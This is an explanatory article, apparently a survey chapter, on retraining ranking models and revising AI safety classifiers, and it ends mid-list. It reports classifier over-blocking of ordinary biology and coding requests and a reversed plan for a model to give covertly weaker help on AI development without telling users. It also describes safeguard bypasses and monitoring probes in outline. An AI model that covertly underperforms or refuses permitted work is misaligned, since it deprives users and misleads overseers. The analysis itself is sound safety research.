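normalised entropy = average log loss / [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

A lower normalised entropy is better. If 1% of ads get a click, the denominator is 0.056, so a model with an average log loss of 0.040 scores 0.71. Unlike AUC, normalised entropy gets worse when estimates are badly calibrated.

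In the main test, the new ranker's normalised entropy was 0.81% lower than the production system's. In the ageing test, this advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points per day. At that rate it would disappear in about 16 days, but the test covered only four. The daily loss is also only about half the 0.1% change that counted as statistically significant in the main test. The team now fine-tunes the model every day on the three most recent days of outcomes. Preparing the data, training the model and releasing it take time, so the live weights are still one to two days behind.

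At the Russian technology company Yandex, a large model summarises each user's history in advance as an embedding, a list of numbers that a smaller model combines with recent events when the user loads a page. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of staleness in this system, an out-of-date embedding and out-of-date weights in the model that produces it.

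The researchers measured how much the new models reduced the existing ranker's log loss per click on stored search ads. Using a six-month-old version of the large model cut this gain by 3.40 percentage points, while using five-day-old embeddings cut it by 0.38. For scale, versions of the system gained about 12 to 15 points in other tests on the same kind of ad.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than frequent embedding updates, but the time spans they compare differ greatly. Per day, the old embeddings lost about 0.08 points and the old weights only about 0.02. The conclusion still makes sense for Yandex because a weekly update limits the age of every embedding, whereas weights keep ageing until someone retrains the model. Training had also prepared the model for old embeddings by hiding the latest two days of history from the large model, so other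 systems may tolerate old embeddings less well.

Yu and colleagues studied a much shorter period, using an hour of stored data to compare a model that received no updates with one updated every 10 minutes. Without updates, average AUC was 0.19% lower on data from the ad company Avazu, 1.29% lower on ByteDance's data and 2.24% lower on Criteo's. The updated model had also learned from more examples, so freshness may not explain the whole difference. Sending only the largest 5% of changes lowered AUC by just 0.05% to 0.07%, which suggests that a small share of the weights provides most of the benefit.

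These studies use different measures, so their losses can't be compared directly. Even with a single measure, Yu and colleagues found a more than tenfold difference between datasets. A team would need to run such a test on its own data before choosing a schedule.

### Forgetting patterns that return

A model that adapts quickly may lose patterns it will need again, such as what people buy before Christmas. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a test for this. They split the data into an earlier and a later period and train two models, an old one on the earlier period alone and a new one on both. They then test both models on held-out data from each period:

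- Plasticity = new model's score on the later period − old model's score on the later period
- Stability = 1 − (old model's score on the earlier period − new model's score on the earlier period)

High plasticity means retraining helped the model adapt. Stability below 1 means the new model does worse than the old one on data from the earlier period.

The researchers tried three algorithms on five-star book reviews from 1,488 Goodreads users. To force a change, they gave half of the books in the later period new identities, so the algorithms would treat them as unknown. They scored each algorithm by the share of users whose held-out book appeared in its top 20 recommendations.

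| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending what similar users liked | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation (BPRMF) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| Neural network (NeuMF) | 1.008 | 0.276 |

The most adaptable algorithm was also the least stable, which fits a trade-off, but the evidence for forgetting is weak. Two of the three algorithms improved on the earlier period, and the third lost about one percentage point, or 16 users. The new models were retrained on all the old data, so forgetting was unlikely. Their training data also included what users read later, which can help predict those users' earlier choices. Forgetting is a greater risk for a model fine-tuned only on the last three days, but this experiment did not measure that risk.

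### Retraining only when it pays

The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had no scientific method for choosing a schedule, but a simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose one retraining costs K, and each day of age adds c to the daily cost of using the model. Retraining every T days then costs K/T + cT/2 per day on average, which is lowest when:

T = √(2K / c)

If retraining costs $5,000 and the daily loss grows by $100 each day, the best interval between retrainings is 10 days. If the loss grew four times as fast, it would be five days. The formula assumes that quality declines steadily, as it roughly did in Ploshkin and colleagues' four-day test.

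Estimating c is the hard part. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), which also weighs the cost of staleness against the cost of retraining, acknowledges that some organisations can't put a price on a stale model because its effects are spread out or disputed. When a system updates almost continuously, developers have to decide how much the model should learn from each new observation rather than when to retrain it.

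A team could instead watch the model's errors and retrain when they rise. Whether this works better than a fixed schedule depends on the model and on how the data change. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared fixed schedules with triggers of this kind in 3,933 simulated runs. Each model had a limited number of retrainings and faced a sudden, gradual or recurring change in its data. When models stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat the triggers after sudden and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data. A trigger based on the error rate often used up its retrainings on random noise before the real change came, and a statistical change detector missed gradual changes. Triggers did better only when old patterns kept returning.

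For models that also learned from every new example, the schedule made no difference large enough to matter in practice in any of 54 comparisons.

Dasari used simple linear classifiers, not recommenders, and the correct labels arrived at once. With late purchases, a trigger would probably do even worse, because the errors would take longer to show up. RecSys' *Accepted Contributions* (2026), the paper list of a recommender-systems conference, includes a study of RTagent, a more flexible program that learns when to retrain and whether to do so fully or partially. It outperformed fixed schedules on film ratings from MovieLens and on data from the review site Yelp. A learned policy may therefore improve on a fixed schedule, at least on stored data, although a poor trigger can do worse than one.

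### AI agents that run the experiments

Retraining updates a model's weights, but engineers also try to improve its design. At Kuaishou, AI agents now do much of this design work. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes the system, called AgentX-Model. One agent reads research papers and earlier results and proposes an experiment, which a separate reviewer checks. Another agent then writes the code, trains and tests the model, and revises it. People set the goals and decide what to deploy.

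In about 25 days, the system completed 636 experiments that changed a model, and 560 of them (88%) produced a higher AUC than the business's baseline model. This shows that agents can run many experiments and produce working models. Yang and colleagues point out that it does not mean 88% of the agents' ideas were good.

An experiment counted as a win if it beat the baseline AUC by more than 0.000001, but rerunning the same code typically changed AUC by 0.001 to 0.002, so many small wins could be noise. The largest gains are more convincing. In the setting that supplied 527 of the experiments, the best model gained 0.024, about 10 times the usual variation. In the hardest setting, only 19 of 47 experiments beat the baseline, and the best gain of 0.0018 could easily be luck.

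The other problem is that most experiments started from a model that earlier experiments had already improved. Such an experiment could make its starting model worse and still beat the baseline. Of the 102 experiments that applied a paper's idea directly to a baseline, 71 (70%) beat it. In the largest setting, Yang and colleagues also checked whether an experiment beat every earlier model it built on. Only 7 of 77 refinements and 5 of 120 combinations did.

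The live evidence is more limited, but it matters because offline gains do not always carry over to users. Yang and colleagues report the five latest A/B tests, all with positive results. One model increased watch time by 0.3% to 0.8% while needing about 10% less computation, and another raised advertising spending in a target group by 15% to 20%. Some of the designs probably help the business, but the success rate is unknown because the researchers do not say how many other live tests failed. They also report the gains only as rough ranges, without margins of error.

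One new design raised offline AUC from 0.7737 to 0.7789, but a business review then found that the model's predictions were too high in live use. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it could not reveal this calibration fault.

The agents first made the training penalty for miscalibration 10 times larger, but the model's built-in correction hardly changed. They then calculated a correction factor by dividing the actual total in the training data by the predicted total. The first run failed, with an AUC of 0.5. In two more runs of the same code, the factor raised the ratio of predicted to actual outcomes from 0.952 to 0.963 and from 0.948 to 0.960, removing about 23% of the error in each.

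This repair was only partial, and the agents tested it only offline. The versions they repaired had underpredicted on stored data, but the original model had overpredicted in live use, so a factor that raises predictions might not fix the original fault. The repaired versions also kept only about a third of the original gain in AUC, and this remaining gain is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

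## Turning feedback into a new safety classifier

The labels for a safety classifier depend on a written policy that defines harm, while a ranker's labels come from users' clicks and purchases. When complaints and reports of missed harm come in, the team can change the classifier's threshold, the policy or the model.

### Threshold, policy and model

A simplified calculation shows why a new threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while retraining can reduce both. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful ones follow the same curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the average harmless score, then:

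- False positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- Share of harm missed = Φ(t − d)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table compares a current model (d = 4) with a retrained model (d = 5) that separates the two groups better.

| False positive rate | Harm missed, current model | Harm missed, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.6% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.13% | 16% | 2.3% |
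| 0.05% | 24% | 4.4% |

Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. For the current model, a threshold that cuts false positives from 0.13% to 0.05% also raises missed harm from 16% to 24%. Retraining can reduce both, making the same cut in false positives while lowering missed harm from 16% to 4.4%.

Rewriting the policy changes which requests count as harmful, so error rates from before and after are not comparable. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 coding requests a day, of which 600 break the policy and 400 are false positives. The company then decides to allow one kind of security work that accounts for 300 of the 600. The classifier hasn't changed, but it now has 700 false positives. If the team retrains it to follow the new policy, it may stop flagging those 300 requests, which would cut flags by 30% but leave the original 400 false positives.

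### The safety margin

A team that fears rare but severe harm may deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe then get through.

Basic decision theory shows when a margin makes sense. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request and L the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking costs less on average when:

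p > B / (B + L)

If letting harm through is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the team should block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the cut-off is about 0.01%, and a request at that level is almost certainly innocent. A fallback makes a wrong block less harmful, which justifies a lower cut-off. When estimating the harm of letting a request through, the team should count only what the model adds beyond what the person could do with other tools.

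A margin also gives some protection against people who disguise their requests. If a disguise lowers the estimated probability of harm from 5% to 0.5%, the request falls below a 1% cut-off but is still above a 0.1% one.

A team can create a margin by lowering the classifier's threshold or by writing a policy that covers whole topics. The additional requests that a lower threshold blocks mostly resemble harmful ones, while a broad policy also blocks questions that nobody would confuse with harmful ones.

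### Choosing which cases to label

Labeling is expensive, so teams try to label the conversations that will improve the model. They commonly pick conversations with scores near the threshold, where the model is least certain, or those on which two models disagree. Neither method finds mistakes that all the models make with confidence. Appeals and bounty reports can reveal some of those mistakes, but only a random sample shows how common each error is across all traffic.

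A chat model can also help with the selection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each of its responses. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm and whether it refused the request, and adds a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

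On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the same rates applied, about one in 130 flagged conversations would be harmful, compared with one in 10,000 chosen at random. The flags would be far too inaccurate for blocking conversations but very useful for choosing which ones to review. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both missed.

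Once a team has found a hard case, someone has to decide how to label it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), of Cisco, argue that short category definitions are too vague for this. But a definition detailed enough to settle real boundary cases contains more than a person can keep in mind, so reviewers fall back on intuition and their labels drift away from the written rules. Berlin and Swanda propose using AI to help write detailed rules for each category.

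Some disagreement among reviewers comes from unclear policy, and collecting more labels won't fix it. If two careful reviewers read the same rule and label the same item differently, the team needs to clarify the rule. Detailed rules make labels more consistent but not necessarily correct, because a bad rule can lead reviewers to agree on the wrong label.

Finding hard cases also requires access to conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' data, partly to identify false positives. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data. Some customers objected, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a replacement that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer does any human review. This is better for privacy but probably gives Anthropic fewer examples of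 its classifiers' mistakes.

### Writing examples from a policy

Real examples of severe harm are too rare to train a classifier on, so developers can have an AI model write them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the process:

1. People write a constitution, a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, recipes for mustard are fine but recipes for mustard gas are not.
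2. Claude writes many requests and answers for every class of content, both allowed and blocked.
3. The developers create variations, for example by translating the examples into other languages and imitating the style of known attempts to get past safeguards.
4. They train the classifiers on the results, along with a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor, which helps to reduce false positives.

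The main advantage is speed, because when a new kind of misuse appears, the team can add a rule and generate thousands of examples without waiting for real cases. The method also makes it easy to produce pairs like mustard and mustard gas, which share most of their words but should be classified differently. In its account of the 2026 system, Anthropic named targeted examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless content as a way to make future versions more accurate.

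However, the examples can only be as good as the rules in the constitution. If the constitution doesn't mention a common harmless topic that resembles a forbidden one, the training data may contain few examples of the harmless topic, and the classifier may block it.

Anthropic tested the first version of the classifiers with 10,000 AI-written attempts to obtain forbidden content. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded; with them, 4.4% did. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The extra computation the classifiers required was a bigger obstacle than the added refusals.

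### From separate checks to a cascade

In the first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer, each on its own. But an answer's meaning can depend on the request. "Use twice as much and leave it overnight" could refer to bread dough or to a poison.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request and repeats the check as the chat model writes. The researchers set the thresholds so that the old and new systems each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. At that refusal rate, the new system had less than half as many serious successful attacks per attempt, though both counts were small. The design itself probably explains most of the improvement, because the researchers used a classifier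 trained on requests, without any special training for reading exchanges.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now had to read every answer. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade, with a cheap first stage in front of a stronger second one. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then:

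cost per exchange = c₁ + e·c₂

The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two together used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The original exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the new system. More of this reduction came from switching to a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which cut compute threefold by itself, than from the cascade.

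A cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. This keeps false positives low, but the second stage can't correct a miss by the first. If the first stage sends 99% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, overall recall is 94%. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test collections.

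The final design replaces the first stage with a probe, a very small model that reads the chat model's internal activity. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe calculates:

score = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is a list of numbers from inside the chat model, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the values inside the brackets over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not make a whole answer look harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the chat model has already computed a. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, since each detects some harm that the other misses.

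| Design | Cost relative to the first version | Approximate added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 1 | 24% |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 36% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.28 | 7% |
| Cascade with probes | 0.04 | 1% |

The last column applies the compute ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report to the first version's 23.7%. These estimates are rough because the chat models differed, but the last one is close to Anthropic's own figure of about 1%.

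### Claude Fable 5 at launch

The cascade had a 0.05% flag rate under a policy that covered only weapons of mass destruction. Claude Fable 5's classifiers covered much broader topics, with a wide safety margin.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted organisations. When the classifiers flagged a Fable request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Opus 4.8 also answered requests flagged as suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model.

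Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and gave several reasons. The underlying model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In biology, Anthropic no longer thought blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because the model could now do real scientific tasks and well-resourced groups might misuse it. A broad classifier also allowed an earlier release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

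The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags, and it counts a whole session even if only one request triggered a fallback. In a session of 20 requests, a flag rate of 0.26% per request would produce a 5% chance of at least one flag. The figure is therefore different from a false positive rate, although a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US described it as a false positive rate of roughly 5%.

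An average can also hide large differences between users. The same practitioner said that ordinary terms in defensive security work, such as the standard identifiers for known software flaws, often triggered the fallback. A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI triggered it by asking "What is protein?", according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

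An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
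| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. The safeguards also blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions each, that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10). The result for computer security doesn't contradict the practitioners' complaints, since textbook questions are very different from work on real code.

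The biology result shows a serious problem for students and teachers, but it does not show that the classifier was malfunctioning. Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all biology, so even a classifier that followed the policy perfectly would have blocked the giraffe question. The fix therefore had to include a narrower policy.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

The angriest reaction was to a safeguard that Anthropic had designed to be invisible. In the system card, the technical document released with the model, Anthropic said that Fable would give users less effective help with developing frontier language models and would not notify them. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy official, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that the policy would interfere with academic research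 and make benchmark results unreliable. They also asked how users could trust a model that might get worse without warning.

Anthropic reversed the decision late on June 10 and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It had originally reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives.

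The technical part of this argument is sound. A notice gives an attacker the result of every attempt, so the attacker can keep rephrasing until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the company has to block more requests near the boundary, including more from innocent users. Anthropic had made a related point about its 2025 public test of the first Constitutional Classifiers, where participants saw an automatic grade of how well each attempt had worked. It considered this feedback one reason the test was easier to beat than a real deployment would be.

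However, if users can't tell when a hidden safeguard has affected an answer, the team loses the complaints it needs to correct its classifier. Outsiders can't check whether false positives are rare, and a researcher might publish results without knowing that a safeguard had weakened the answers. A company that relies on complaints to narrow its safeguards therefore has strong reasons to accept a visible safeguard, even if it covers more requests.

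In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited Anthropic for acting quickly but wrote that the change had not fully repaired the broken trust. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of restrictions altogether. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### The July classifier

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a retrained cybersecurity classifier.

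According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not quantify that increase in its announcement. The retraining reduced missed detections but increased false positives, much as lowering the threshold for flagging would have done.

By Anthropic's own account, the safety gain was small. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the earlier formula, L was close to zero for this behaviour, which supports the critics' view that blocking it was not worth the false positives. The main argument for blocking it is that a narrow bypass may be a step towards a more dangerous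 one. Anthropic was also trying to resolve the government's concerns while its best models were offline.

When Fable returned, Anthropic published the policy behind the cybersecurity classifiers. It divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until access controls improve |
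| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

"Dual-use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do. Because the categories are published, users can tell whether a fallback is a classifier error, as when a programmer's debugging request triggers it, or a result of the policy, as when a penetration tester's request does. Complaints about the two call for different remedies. Anthropic invited both kinds of feedback and opened a programme for researchers to report ways around the safeguards.

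Many users noticed only that the model seemed worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer blog post, recalls that people in July thought Anthropic had weakened Fable itself. An outside benchmarking company found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The August biology update

Anthropic announced a much narrower biology classifier on August 7. The team rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with dangerous uses.

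In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products, though this figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier misses harmful requests more often. Users now face far fewer interruptions when they ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

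The August update combined a policy change with retraining, so the 85% can't be credited to either alone. Detailed rules probably mattered a great deal, because the launch classifier had blocked nearly the whole subject. A higher threshold might also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let through more of the dangerous research requests.

Anthropic's case for caution is strongest for those requests. In tests, the company found that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and such a person can present the work as ordinary research. The caution also hinders legitimate biologists and drug developers.

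### Version 5.1 and verified access

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Customers had been pressing for fewer interventions. The founder of one AI company said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

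Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still may not write programs to exploit them. Anthropic also describes the result as 60% fewer false positives, but this is a different measure, since interventions per session can fall when the company allows more. Because the comparison is with the previous safeguards, some of the reduction may come from undoing the extra coding flags that users had seen since July.

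In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic explains that it also made a change in the opposite direction, choosing a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1 still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The 60% is therefore the combined result of a more permissive policy, a more precise classifier and a cautious margin.

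The remaining safeguards measurably reduce performance. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same underlying model. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted unrelated tasks. Some of the gap could be normal variation between runs, but falling back to a weaker model would probably lower the score. paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Sending a request to an older model can therefore carry its own risk.

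Such scores can also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes this point and also argues that testing without the classifiers measures a model that the public can't use.

Better classifiers can't resolve every complaint. A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request, and no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart. Anthropic recognises in its policy that the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. Checking users' identities adds this information. If one in 1,000 people who send a certain request is an attacker, but only one in 100,000 verified professionals who send it is, blocking it is justified for the first group but perhaps not for the second.

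Anthropic has increasingly taken this approach. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes how the company keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model and directs professionals to expanded verification programmes for access to Mythos. This allows the company to keep a wide safety margin for the public while hindering the people most affected less, though professionals who can't get verified still face the public safeguards.

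## Why live data differ from test data, and how to detect and correct for it

Verified access, narrower policies and retraining all change a classifier's error rates, but a team can measure the new rates only on data it already has. Live data differ from those data and keep changing. This distribution shift can make a model less useful even if nobody has changed it.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the model's input, such as a request or a viewer's history, and y the outcome the model predicts, such as harm or a click. P(x) describes the mix of inputs, P(y) the share of each outcome, and P(y|x) the chance of each outcome for a given input. Statisticians name a shift after the distribution that changes.

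| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Ranking example | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of each outcome for a given input | A film service opens in a new country, where viewers have different histories | Chatbot users start pasting in long documents instead of asking short questions |
| Label shift | The share of each outcome | What the inputs behind each outcome look like | During a sale, more clicks lead to purchases, but buyers look the same as before | After a violent event, more posts are hateful, but the hateful posts use the same language |
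| Concept shift | The chance of each outcome for a given input | Often the mix of inputs | In January, the same viewers no longer want Christmas films | An innocent emoji becomes a code word for a drug |

A real change often combines several of these three kinds of shift. For example, new viewers may have arrived and tastes may have changed since a ranker was last trained. Some shifts also come from the model's own decisions or from people trying to evade it. Telling the three kinds apart is still useful because each statistical correction assumes that one part of the data distribution has stayed fixed, and can give badly wrong answers if it hasn't.

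### When harm becomes rarer

Label shift can sharply reduce a classifier's precision without affecting its recall or false positive rate. The classifier in the first section's example had 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. The table shows how its precision changes with the number of harmful cases.

| Harmful cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
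| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 2% |

When harmful cases fall from 100 to 10 per million, precision falls from about 16% to about 2%. Reviewers read 53 false flags for every correct one, up from about five. The classifier still separates harmful from harmless content as well as before, but reviewers could easily conclude that it has got worse. The total number of flags falls by only 14%, so a team that tracks only that number might not notice the change.

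Conversely, if harmful cases surge to 1,000 per million, precision looks much better even though ten times as many get through.

### New policies and new upstream models

Teams cause some shifts themselves. A new policy is a sudden concept shift, and monitoring inputs or scores can't reveal it because neither has changed. The team has to relabel its stored examples under the new rules before it can compare error rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, left successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier out of their main comparison because Meta had changed the list of harms as well as the model.

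An update to another model can also change a classifier's inputs. The probes in Anthropic's cascade read the chat model's internal activity. If Anthropic replaces the chat model, the probes' inputs change even when users send identical requests.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings to simulate an update to the language model. A noise level of 0.02 cut the classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8.

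These results show that a classifier can fail badly while reporting high confidence, but they don't show that real updates cause such failures. The noise was also much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They say it turns each embedding by about 1 degree, but by their own formula, 0.02 is the typical noise in each of 896 dimensions. The total noise is therefore 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

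Real model updates do less damage to probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of safety probe on two open chat models, then compressed or fine-tuned the models without changing the probes. After compression, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused such a drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one case in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Retrained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed.

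AUC can also stay high while a classifier becomes unusable. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with another public version without changing the probe or threshold. Across 16 updates, AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but in the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is then 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does AUC. But the unchanged threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it.

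Most of the large increases came from replacing a raw language model with a version trained to follow instructions, which would be an unusual change in a live product. Four of the updates each replaced a released chat model with its successor.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
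| Llama 8B Instruct, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct, 2 to 2.5 | 1.0 | 74%, 70% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.2 | 73%, 74% | 0.978, 0.977 |

Two of the four updates made little difference. The Mistral update is the most worrying because it would have looked like an improvement. False positives almost disappeared, so users would have complained less, but the probe's recall fell by half.

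A probe that still works after a model update may keep its old weaknesses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes trained on four base models still worked on those models' successors. But the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts in one set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly reacting to alarming words.

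### Unfamiliar requests

Classifiers that read text directly can also struggle when the requests change. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Its accuracy on all the prompts together was 85.3%, which people sometimes misquote as its score on the public prompts.

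The new set also had a larger share of harmful prompts, 93% compared with about 62% in the public set. This difference explains little of the drop, because Young's totals imply that recall on harmful prompts alone fell from about 90% to roughly a third.

It is less clear why recall fell so far. The classifiers may have seen the public prompts during training, which would inflate their scores on those prompts. Young also wrote the new prompts to be difficult, so the drop is probably larger than ordinary new traffic would cause.

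The results also don't show which classifier a team should choose, because a program that flagged everything would score 93% on a set where 93% of the prompts are harmful. The small version of Llama Guard 3 did best on the new prompts, at 51.0%, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts across the whole test.

The length of an input can matter as much as its wording. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's chat models perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A team that tests only on short, single questions would miss these failures.

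### Detecting a shift

Fresh labels are scarce, so most detectors compare live inputs or scores with those from an earlier period. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Save the scores of several hundred requests from a period when the classifier worked well.
2. Collect the scores of the latest requests, such as the last 100.
3. Measure how much the two sets differ.
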